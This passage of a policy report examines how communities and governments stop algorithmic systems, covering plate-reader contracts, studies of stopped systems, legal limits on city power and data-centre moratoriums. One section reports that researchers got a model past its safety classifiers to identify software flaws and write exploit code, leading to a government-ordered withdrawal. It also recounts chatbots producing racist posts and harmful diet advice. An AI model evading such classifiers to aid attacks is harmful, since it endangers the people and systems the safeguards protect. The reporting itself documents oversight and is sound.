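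Cancelling early can be cheap. Commissioners in Monroe County, Indiana, ended their contract more than a year before it was due to expire and agreed to spend $3,000 on removing six cameras. San Diego's five-year agreement would have lasted until late 2028, but the surveillance ordinance separately allowed the council to withdraw permission every year.

The best time to settle these terms is before the cameras go up, as Berkeley's police oversight board argued to the city council in a March 2026 memo (City of Berkeley, 2026). The board warned that once officers depend on the system, new equipment and retraining make it too expensive to leave, and the company can raise its prices or refuse to change how it handles data. The board was also concerned about a clause on what happens to data after the contract ends. A city that negotiated the right to unplug the cameras itself, and a deadline for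 removing them and deleting the data, would have much less need to cover cameras with plastic bags.

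## Who usually stops a system, and how long does it take?

San Diego's plate readers were turned off because an elected council withdrew its permission, but few recorded cases end that way. Three research projects have collected cases of algorithms that somebody stopped or tried to stop. In each collection, the organisation running or supplying the system ended its use more often than a court did.

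### Owners, agencies and courts

Perez built the largest collection from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He took the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

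| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| Order by an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Private organisations can act very fast when a system embarrasses them publicly. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist posts. Agencies can also act quickly if a system needs their permission to run. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and in 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. Cities usually don't need a licence to score benefit claimants, so agencies have no licence to suspend.

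An agency that has no licence to withdraw might not act until the system is no longer in use. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition on customers in more than 200 stores and stopped in 2020, when Reuters published an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission announced a five-year ban in 2023, and the court order imposing it is dated February 2024. The order went further than the company's own decision by barring the technology from its shops until 2029 and giving it 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any software derived from them. The only proof of deletion the order required was a sworn statement from the company.

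The figure of 41 court orders probably overstates what courts achieved. It includes the Robodebt ruling, which came after the Australian government had given up the disputed method, and a 2020 Italian judgment that required Deliveroo to change how it ranked riders. In 2022, a São Paulo judge halted facial recognition in the metro after the public defender and several civil rights groups sued under Brazil's data protection law. Perez counts this as a stop too, but Johnson and colleagues describe the system as proposed, which would make the ruling closer to an early ban.

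Perez's 80 per cent also depends on a strict definition of stopping a system, which excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, and Perez recorded no stop. He seems to have applied this rule inconsistently, because he did record a stop when Uber suspended its driverless testing after a car had killed a pedestrian.

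Perez had no category for legislatures, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in community power. If a city council votes to end a contract, a coder has to file the vote under agency orders or leave it out. A police chief who drops the department's own software is also hard to classify, because the chief is neither a private organisation nor an outside regulator. The 58 agency orders could therefore include decisions by councils and by owners, so nobody can tell from the total how often elected representatives stopped a system.

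### What was missing when nothing stopped the system?

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in each of the 972 other incidents. He concluded that in 340, somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, only one thing needed to stop the system was missing. He found that 506 of these lacked a legal authority to compel the stop, and 126 lacked the technology.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident without access to the other's answers. In 80 per cent of incidents their answers matched on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent they matched on whether a stop had been possible. Perez, who did not read all the incidents himself, settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules he had fixed in advance.

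Those percentages overstate how reliable the models are, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. On what stopped the system, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of incidents, so kappa is (80 − 63) / (100 − 63), or 0.46. On whether a stop was possible, chance would have produced about 41 per cent agreement, and kappa is only 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

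Much of the models' disagreement, in 273 of the 972 incidents, was about whether an existing power had gone unused or no power existed. Perez's own example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows why. It influenced bail and sentencing in American courts for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Perez treats this as a missing authority, because no institution had the job of suspending the program. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using the scores, with some cautions. One could just as well say the court had the power to stop their use and declined to use it.

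Perez acknowledges that the lead of legal gaps over technical ones, 506 to 126, also depends heavily on how one classifies harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez told both models to treat such harm as a missing legal power. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and at least one cited it in 404. Excluding the 249 cases leaves 257 legal gaps, still more than the 126 technical ones. Excluding all 404 leaves only 102, which makes technical gaps more common. This second comparison probably understates the number of legal gaps, because some of the excluded cases might have counted as legal gaps without the rule.

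Police and benefits software mostly causes what he calls economic and societal harm. In those categories, the gap was legal in 257 cases and technical in 25. The categories also include some deepfakes, but the predominance of legal gaps fits the cases in which claimants had to sue under general law. For physical harm, most gaps were technical, with 51 technical and 13 legal.

### Why governments cancelled

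Redden and colleagues studied only automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked specialists in several countries about such systems and searched news reports and official documents for more. They found 61, of which 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including Britain, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law.

The 61 cases include 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, three projects that ended during development, and nine that ended after a pilot. The other 31 systems were already in use. Of those, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. These counts add up to 35, so at least four systems were in both groups.

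The researchers also recorded which factors influenced each of the 61 decisions. Most decisions involved more than one factor, and the average was about 2.4.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
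| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |

Officials named poor performance more than twice as often as bias or privacy. They may have been sincere, since many of the systems did work badly. But poor performance is also easier to admit than discrimination, so the table may understate how much critics' other objections mattered.

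Of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", nine were city councils passing bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, usually after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the last the government dropped the system before a court could review it.

Journalists criticised 17 of the 31 systems that governments withdrew from use, or 55 per cent. This doesn't show that bad publicity leads to withdrawal, because Redden and colleagues didn't collect a comparison group of systems that governments kept. If journalists also criticised 55 per cent of those, coverage would not help predict which systems ended.

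### Why some systems ended in days

Johnson and colleagues did include systems that stayed in use. They searched three incident databases, consulted experts, and chose 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. By the time they wrote, 24 of the systems had been abandoned in at least one place. PredPol is one of the 24, even though many police forces kept it after Los Angeles dropped it. The researchers picked cases that came from different fields and had enough public information to build a timeline, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

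In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to stop the system. The six phases the researchers identified are easiest to follow in one of the fastest cases, that of Tessa, a chatbot the US National Eating Disorders Association had offered since February 2022.

- Discovery: in May 2023, NPR reported that the charity had dismissed its helpline staff, who had voted to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa.
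- Diagnosis: an activist tried the chatbot and found it giving weight-loss advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder.
- Dissemination: five days after NPR's report, she posted screenshots, which spread widely.
- Dialogue: a vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation.
- Decision and death: two days after the post, the charity announced that it was shutting Tessa down.

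A campaign can go through most of the same phases and fail. In May 2019, Jordan launched Takaful, a World Bank-backed programme that uses an algorithm to choose which poor families receive cash. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and published its criticisms in June 2023. After complaints, the government stopped using the algorithm to set the amount of each payment, but it was still using it to decide who was eligible when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

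They attribute such differences to seven factors.

| Factor | Faster end | Slower end or none |
|---|---|---|
| Who encounters the system | Consumers who use it themselves | People it scores without their knowledge |
| The owner's purpose | Stated openly, so critics can dispute it | Left vague |
| What depends on it | Little, as with a chatbot | Other procedures, as with a benefits formula |
| Public notice | Before first use | Months or years afterwards |
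| Access for testing | Anyone can try it | Only staff can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | News coverage or viral posts | Private complaints |
| The law | A specific ban | A lawsuit under older, general law |

Tessa was on the fast side of almost every row, and most police and benefits systems are on the slow side. The algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 is an exception. It was backed by the government, it judged people who had no choice about it, and universities depended on its results. But every student got a grade at the same moment and knew that an algorithm had set it. Protests followed at once, and the exam boards withdrew the grades about a week later. How quickly a system is stopped may therefore depend more on whether people know about it than on whether they are its customers.

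Notice before a system's first use can work even better. Missouri published a proposed formula for deciding who qualified for home care and invited comments. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, and found that many would lose their care. Patients in Arkansas had learned the effect of their state's formula only when their care was cut.

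Johnson and colleagues also found that every system a court or government agency forced out took much longer to end than the others, often several years. This is partly because people sue after an owner has refused to stop, so courts get the cases where owners resist most. The pattern has exceptions outside their sample, such as Italy's quick order against ChatGPT.

### Oregon's child-welfare tool

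Johnson and colleagues use Oregon as their main example of journalism speeding up a decision. They say the state's Department of Human Services halted a four-year-old pilot just two weeks after an Associated Press story. The dates and the department's own explanation make it less clear that the story sped up the decision.

The tool estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of a future investigation. Hotline workers saw the score when deciding whether to send a social worker to the family. The Oregon Department of Human Services introduced it in 2018. By mid-2019 it was more than a pilot, since about 90 per cent of hotline screeners had completed their training and were using it, according to the department's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

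Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use* (2022) reports that the Associated Press published its review in April 2022. On 19 May, at least 19 days later, the department told its staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. Families therefore faced the scores for another six weeks after the announcement.

*Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Senator Ron Wyden asked the Oregon department about racial bias after an earlier story by the same reporters. That story was about the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, not Oregon's, and said it had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. Oregon had modelled its tool on Allegheny's but used only child-welfare records and added a "fairness correction". A department spokesman told the reporters that officials had long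 been considering a new screening process, and that the algorithm would not work with it. He would not say more about why they had replaced it.

The story and the senator's questions probably affected the timing. But the department also had a replacement ready, unlike the Dutch probation service when it learned of the errors in OxRec. The change did not help families Oregon had already investigated, since Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the department had reopened their cases.

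### Which interval is longest?

The table gives approximate times in months for eleven systems. Discovery time runs from first use until the first public evidence of a fault or, for a secret system, until the public first learned it existed. The table gives a range where only the year of an event is known. The early dates for Pittsburgh and all the dates for Tessa come from Johnson and colleagues.

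| System | Who decided | Discovery | Decision | Switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Court | 0 (critics objected before first use) | 49–61 | Under 3 |
| Idaho care budgets | Court | Up to 12 | 50 | Interim order had already restored budgets |
| Robodebt, Australia | Government, during a lawsuit | 12–23 | 35 | Same day |
| Arkansas home care | Court | Under 12 | 17–28 | 7 |
| Michigan fraud findings | Agency, during a lawsuit | Up to 18 | Up to 8 | Same year |
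| Rotterdam risk scores | City | 40–51 | 2–3 | Mid-2021, like the decision |
| Oregon child-welfare tool | State department | 40–51 | 1–2 | 1.5 |
| New Orleans face alerts | Police chief | Over 24 | 0 (she acted before the public knew) | Not recorded |
| San Diego plate readers | Council | 22 | 12 | 4 days |
| Pittsburgh predictive policing | City | 20 | 14 | Same month |
| Tessa chatbot | Charity | 15 | 2 days | Within days |

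Discovery took longest in seven of the eleven cases, and the decision took longest in the other four, all of which involved lawsuits. In Idaho and Arkansas, people felt the cuts at once but spent years in court. In Rotterdam and Oregon, the people being scored could not easily see anything wrong, and the owners gave up the systems within months of the first strong public criticism. A notice published at the start would have helped most in Rotterdam, while claimants in Arkansas needed an interim stop like Idaho's.

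Michigan is the exception among the lawsuits, because its agency gave way within months.

Some of these figures depend on which dates are used. San Diego's plate readers were never secret, so if counting starts at their first use, discovery took no time and the council took almost three years to decide. Pittsburgh took 14 months to decide if the decision was the suspension of the pilot in December 2019, or 23 months if it was the council's permanent ban in September 2020.

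Switching the system off was not the longest step in any case in the table. Arkansas took seven months to do it, and Johnson and colleagues describe officials scrambling to find another way to allot care. Even a short delay can matter, as it did when license plate readers kept recording after cities had told Flock to turn them off.

### The cases nobody sees

The table leaves out systems that are still running, which makes the times look shorter than they are. Takaful had been running for more than four years when Johnson and colleagues studied it, and it has no decision time because nobody had decided to end it. A system the public has never heard of has no discovery time either, however long it has been in use. If the table could include these systems, discovery time would probably exceed decision time by even more.

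All three studies also depend on publicity. Redden and colleagues could find a cancelled system only if a specialist knew of it or somebody had written about it. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented disputes. Perez's database holds incidents that people reported, half of them from 2024 or later, and is more likely to include public harms such as deepfakes than a little-noticed error in a benefits office. The studies may therefore miss systems that were stopped before they harmed anyone.

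Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, show that few recorded incidents lead to a lasting withdrawal. They searched another public repository, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the owner's response. They found 143 entries, and 91 remained after they excluded false matches and systems that the owner had merely updated or later brought back. That is about 4 per cent of the repository, whereas Perez found some kind of stop in 20 per cent of incidents. The two studies used different repositories and definitions, and Perez counts an interruption even if the system later returns.

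Of those 91 systems, 77 were already in use when their owners gave them up. Projects abandoned earlier may be undercounted, because a system that never launches seldom makes the news. For that reason, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build AI. Their review of earlier research found many reasons for abandoning a system that have little to do with public protest, including cost, poor data and a lack of skilled staff.

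In Oregon, the department had also developed a second algorithm, to help decide when foster children could return to their families. It paused that pilot because the data was inadequate, months before it dropped the screening tool. It had considered three more models, including one to predict a child's risk of death or severe injury, but never built them. Ho and Burke reported this near the end of an article about a different tool. Without that article, a researcher counting abandoned systems might well have missed all four.

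Nobody knows what share of deployed systems has been stopped, because nobody knows how many have been deployed. Redden and colleagues found 31 that governments had withdrawn from use, but most of the governments they looked at published no register showing how many systems those governments were running.

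## What lies beyond a city's power to stop?

A city council can end a contract for its own police cameras, but many of the systems that watch, score or advise its residents belong to others, such as the state police, a federal agency or a company based elsewhere. Even when the city owns a system, a mayor or a state legislature can sometimes overrule the council.

### Where a city's power comes from

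The US Constitution doesn't mention cities, which get their powers from their states. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw those powers as it pleases. Some states let a city do only what state law authorises. Most give at least some of their cities home rule, a general power to govern local matters. A home-rule city can usually ban facial recognition without the state's permission, but the state can normally override the ban by passing a conflicting law.

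A city has more power as a buyer than as a regulator. To regulate the cameras in a shop, it needs legal authority over the shop, a definition that will hold up in court and someone to enforce the rule. It can stop renting cameras for its own police by voting on its own spending and perhaps paying a cancellation fee. This probably helps explain why so many cities dropped Flock in 2026, while only a few local governments have ever banned facial recognition in private businesses.

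Federal law also gives governments more freedom when they act as buyers. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court let a public authority set labour terms for a project it was paying for, because it was acting as a private purchaser might. But in 1986 the court had struck down a Wisconsin law that denied state contracts to companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. By the same reasoning, a council can legally stop buying plate readers because it no longer wants them, but a court might strike down a council's refusal to do any business with companies that sell to immigration agents.

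### Mayors and state legislatures

In many cities the mayor can veto what the council passes. San Diego's mayor gave up his veto only after opponents of plate readers had enough votes to override it. Austin's mayor votes as a member of the council and has no veto.

A state legislature is harder for a city to overcome. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, overrides any local ordinance, resolution or rule about the use of AI systems. Austin's TRUST Act and Pflugerville's SAFE Act came after it. The cities could argue that the state didn't mean to override instructions to their own departments, but the state act's wording doesn't clearly exempt them. The state act also limits how governments use AI, including a ban on social scoring. But residents can't sue to enforce it, so a Texan who lost the protection of a local ordinance would have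 to rely on state officials.

Pflugerville's decision to cancel its Flock contract is much safer than its ordinance, because a city that stops paying for cameras isn't regulating anyone. But states can also put pressure on city budgets. A 2021 Texas law penalises cities of more than 250,000 people that cut their police budgets, so a large city that ends a police contract may need to keep that money in the police budget.

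States can also force local officials to cooperate with surveillance, as Louisiana did when it made refusing to work with federal immigration agents a felony. They can stop a technology in more places than any city could, too. Virginia's 2021 ban on facial recognition covered local police across the state, including in towns whose councils might have voted to keep it.

The Constitution protects cities better against the federal government than against their own states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal programme. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) discusses this rule as one of the limits on federal attempts to control state and local AI policy. Congress therefore couldn't make San Diego's police run licence plate readers, though California's legislature probably could.

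### Federal attempts to override local AI law

The broadest federal attempt to block state and local AI laws failed in 2025. A clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill, would have stopped any state or "political subdivision", such as a city or county, from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Hung gives Portland's ban on facial recognition in businesses as an example of a law the clause would have affected. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that supporters then tried and failed to put a similar rule in the annual defence bill.

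The clause would probably have suspended Portland's ban and might have suspended some surveillance ordinances. It would have affected a city less if that city had let a contract expire, because it wouldn't be enforcing a law against anyone.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not itself repeal or suspend any state law, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. It also told officials to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, according to Government Technology.

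The resulting White House framework of March 2026 is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* says it would preserve states' zoning authority over AI infrastructure and their rules on their own use of AI. These exemptions cover most of the powers cities have used to stop algorithms. But they refer to states, so a city might have to persuade a court that they also cover its own purchasing.

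On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as overridden wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes both positions. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act with a law based on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 act, but no court had ruled before the state replaced it. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. A federal lawsuit may therefore lead a state to weaken its law even without a judgment.

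The proposals in Congress have become narrower. A June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations on AI developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve rules for organisations that deploy or use AI, and laws that apply to everyone.

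The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. Trahan said companies needed "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That argument is reasonable for a company that trains one model for the whole country, but it is much weaker for a license plate reader on a particular street, because a local rule there doesn't force the company to build anything different for other cities.

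In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that they would override only weaker state laws. As of 29 November 2026, none of the main federal attempts of the past year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast. In January, the question passes to a House with a Democratic majority. No federal action so far prevents a city council from cancelling a contract.

### Other agencies inside the city limits

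A city can't regulate how federal agencies do their work, so immigration agents can use a facial recognition app on city streets without the council's permission. State police, state universities and highway departments are usually outside a city's control too. Florida's transport department could bar license plate readers from state highways because it controlled those roads, and city councils had no vote on whether or when it did so.

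A city controls its own property, data and staff time, so it can bar cameras from its lamp posts, stop sharing its police records and forbid its officers to request searches. These rules reduce what outside agencies can learn from the city, but they can't shut down those agencies' systems. The city's police can also still use the results, as they did with Project NOLA's alerts and with searches by neighbouring forces.

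Some legal scholars think local bodies should have much more authority. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that a system that allocates welfare or controls access to housing exercises public power, and that the people it governs must authorise it through their own institutions. Mei and Broyde would let tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies approve or reject algorithmic tools "within their own domains". They would also let cities decline federal funding conditions, much as New Orleans refused a policing grant in September 2026.

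Their theory draws on early modern Protestant political thought and American constitutional law. It describes what the law should recognise, not what a tenant council could win in court today. It would help the Brooklyn tenants whose landlord wanted to control their front door with facial recognition. But a right limited to a community's own domain doesn't settle what happens when a system serves many communities at once.

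European municipalities also depend on powers that national law gives them. Rotterdam and Amsterdam could drop their own welfare models, but not RTI-G, which belonged to the national police. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and lets national governments pass stricter rules on live and retrospective facial recognition, but it doesn't give cities that power. A European council therefore has about as much power as an American one over the systems it buys, but usually less power to regulate, although its residents can also turn to a national data protection regulator.

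### Models served from somewhere else

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are even harder for a city to stop. A council can forbid its staff to use one, cancel its subscriptions and block the service on the city's network, but the model will still run in data centres elsewhere and residents can still use it on their phones. Landlords and employers in the city may also have built it into software for screening tenants or job applicants. A city with enough home-rule power could restrict those uses, as Portland restricts shops' use of facial recognition, but it would first have to find out who was using the model in this way.

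A national government with authority over the company can act on the model itself. Italy's regulator got ChatGPT blocked in Italy within about a day. In June 2026, the US government caused the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

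At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were unavailable worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

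The decision came three days after the release, and shutting the model off took less than seven hours, far faster than San Diego's withdrawal of its plate readers. But Anthropic's customers had an easier fallback than most public agencies do, because the order left the company's other models running.

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before their release.

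### Was the June order justified?

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the technique exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

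If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 reduced the danger very little, because attackers could have used another model. But the government had to decide before the tests were finished, and interim stops are meant for such cases. It is harder to say whether the government should have been able to impose one by private letter.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately and without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

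It isn't clear that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China. A more basic problem is that people who send Fable 5 questions receive only its answers, not its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. In 2016, the department itself had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

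The government could reply that rivals can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the same regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic, thinks answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology, though that wouldn't obviously justify blocking every answer. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

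### The missing public process

The government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and people could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that such private letters keep the public from knowing about the threat. Users had no notice and no hearing, and nobody had set public conditions for turning the models back on. Italy's regulator had at least published the conditions OpenAI had to meet.

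At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the rules didn't require one. S&P Global (2026) reported that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had first raised concerns with the White House. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models, but told another member that more regulation did not mean more national security.

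Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a legal process "grounded in technical facts", but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the June order failed this test. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Rozenshtein and the legal research group LawAI also want Congress to set standards and a procedure. An executive order on advanced AI, signed ten days before the letter, had created no such procedure. Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may halt a model and expressly does not authorise compulsory approval before release.

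The government can also delay a model without issuing an order. That June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it objected. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. Residents who wanted either model stopped or brought back had no formal way to take part in the decision.

The June withdrawal was fast mainly because one company controlled all access to the models. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a chokepoint. But in this case the chokepoint was access controlled by Anthropic, which was subject to American law. If Anthropic had published the weights for anyone to download, thousands of copies would have kept running after the same letter.

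### Data centres as local leverage

AI models depend on data centres, and local governments have a lot of power over what gets built. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

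Many councils had acted before the vote. At least 100 localities had approved moratoriums by July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500. The AI Now Institute, a research group that supports these measures, recommends in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* that a pause last at least 180 days so residents have time to take part.

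A town that refuses a data centre can prevent local noise, demand for water and loss of land. It can also threaten to refuse, and the company might then agree to pay for new power lines, use less water or publish figures on its pollution. An outright ban rules out such a deal but is much easier to enforce, since nobody can secretly build a large data centre.

Refusing a data centre does not turn off a model. If a company serves a chatbot from 20 data centres and a town refuses the twenty-first, the chatbot still works in that town. Closing a running data centre would probably just move the work elsewhere, and new zoning rules usually let existing lawful uses continue. A vote against a data centre also does not affect the plate readers or benefits software that the town itself uses. If enough places refused, they could slow the growth of computing capacity and make AI more expensive, but no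 single town can do that.

The developer can also build in a neighbouring area. AI Now Institute describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can also raise electricity bills across a whole service region, including in a town that refused to host it.

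Supporters of moratoriums therefore want states or Congress to act too. In 2026, New York became the first state to impose a pause. It stopped issuing state environmental permits for up to a year, by executive order, for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Their proposal is the one most clearly aimed at AI itself, and it has gained little support.

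A wider moratorium makes it harder to move a project to the next town, but it also takes the choice away from communities that want the project. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, and the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support.

Brookings argues that moratoriums alone don't slow the national expansion and can leave a community no better informed when they end. It wants towns to use the time to collect data, hold public meetings and negotiate agreements with developers, and it warns that broad permanent bans could harm the digital economy. Its criticism of moratoriums is fair when a council passes one and then does nothing. But researchers' estimates of the effects vary greatly because companies keep their data private, and a company has more reason to disclose its data while the town can still say no. A short moratorium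 with a list of questions for the developer seems easier to defend than immediate approval or a permanent ban.

Federal proposals have so far sought to restrict zoning less than other local powers, although SiliconANGLE reported that the White House also wants Congress to speed up federal permits for data centres. A town could try to use zoning to ask for promises about the AI as well as the building, such as a promise not to run police facial recognition there. But although its inspectors can measure noise and water from outside the fence, they would have to rely on the company to say which models its servers were running.

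## What would a community right to shut down a system have to contain?

San Diego's council was able to end the use of plate readers partly because a local ordinance gave it a yearly vote on them. Residents of most cities have no such regular chance to object, and people scored by a benefits office usually have even less say. No existing proposal would give either group a complete right to shut a system down, but several researchers have worked out parts of such a right.

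### A timed power to override

The most detailed design is in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025), which covers software that runs electricity grids, heating in public buildings and traffic lights. It proposes three levels of stop, each with a time limit.

| Who can order the stop | Longest stop | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | 4 hours | Immediate danger |
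| Municipal controller | 72 hours | Unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service beyond an agreed limit |
| Civic board that includes community members | 30 days | Serious, persistent or systemic harm |

Any resident may request an override, but only the controller or the board can order the two longer overrides. The system then switches to a fallback that engineers have tested in advance. Traffic lights, for example, go back to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians time to cross in every cycle.

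Monitors measure the system's effects continuously, so officials don't have to wait for a complaint. One monitor compares how much two groups lose relative to their needs. Suppose a power shortage cuts 6 per cent of the electricity that customers with medical needs would have used, and 4 per cent of everyone else's. The ratio is 6 / 4, or 1.5. Mushkani suggests a limit of 1.2, so this shortage would justify an override. Each city would set its own limits after public discussion.

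In a simulated shortage of 76.5 megawatt-hours, the override reduced the loss to customers with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 megawatt-hours to 14.2. The figures imply that these customers accounted for only about a quarter of demand. Relative to demand, their loss fell from 5.61 times that of other customers to 0.69 times. In a simulated street grid, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 seconds to 56, while the average delay for vehicles rose by six seconds. In a community centre, keeping the heating on for older people in the evening used about 1 per cent more energy.

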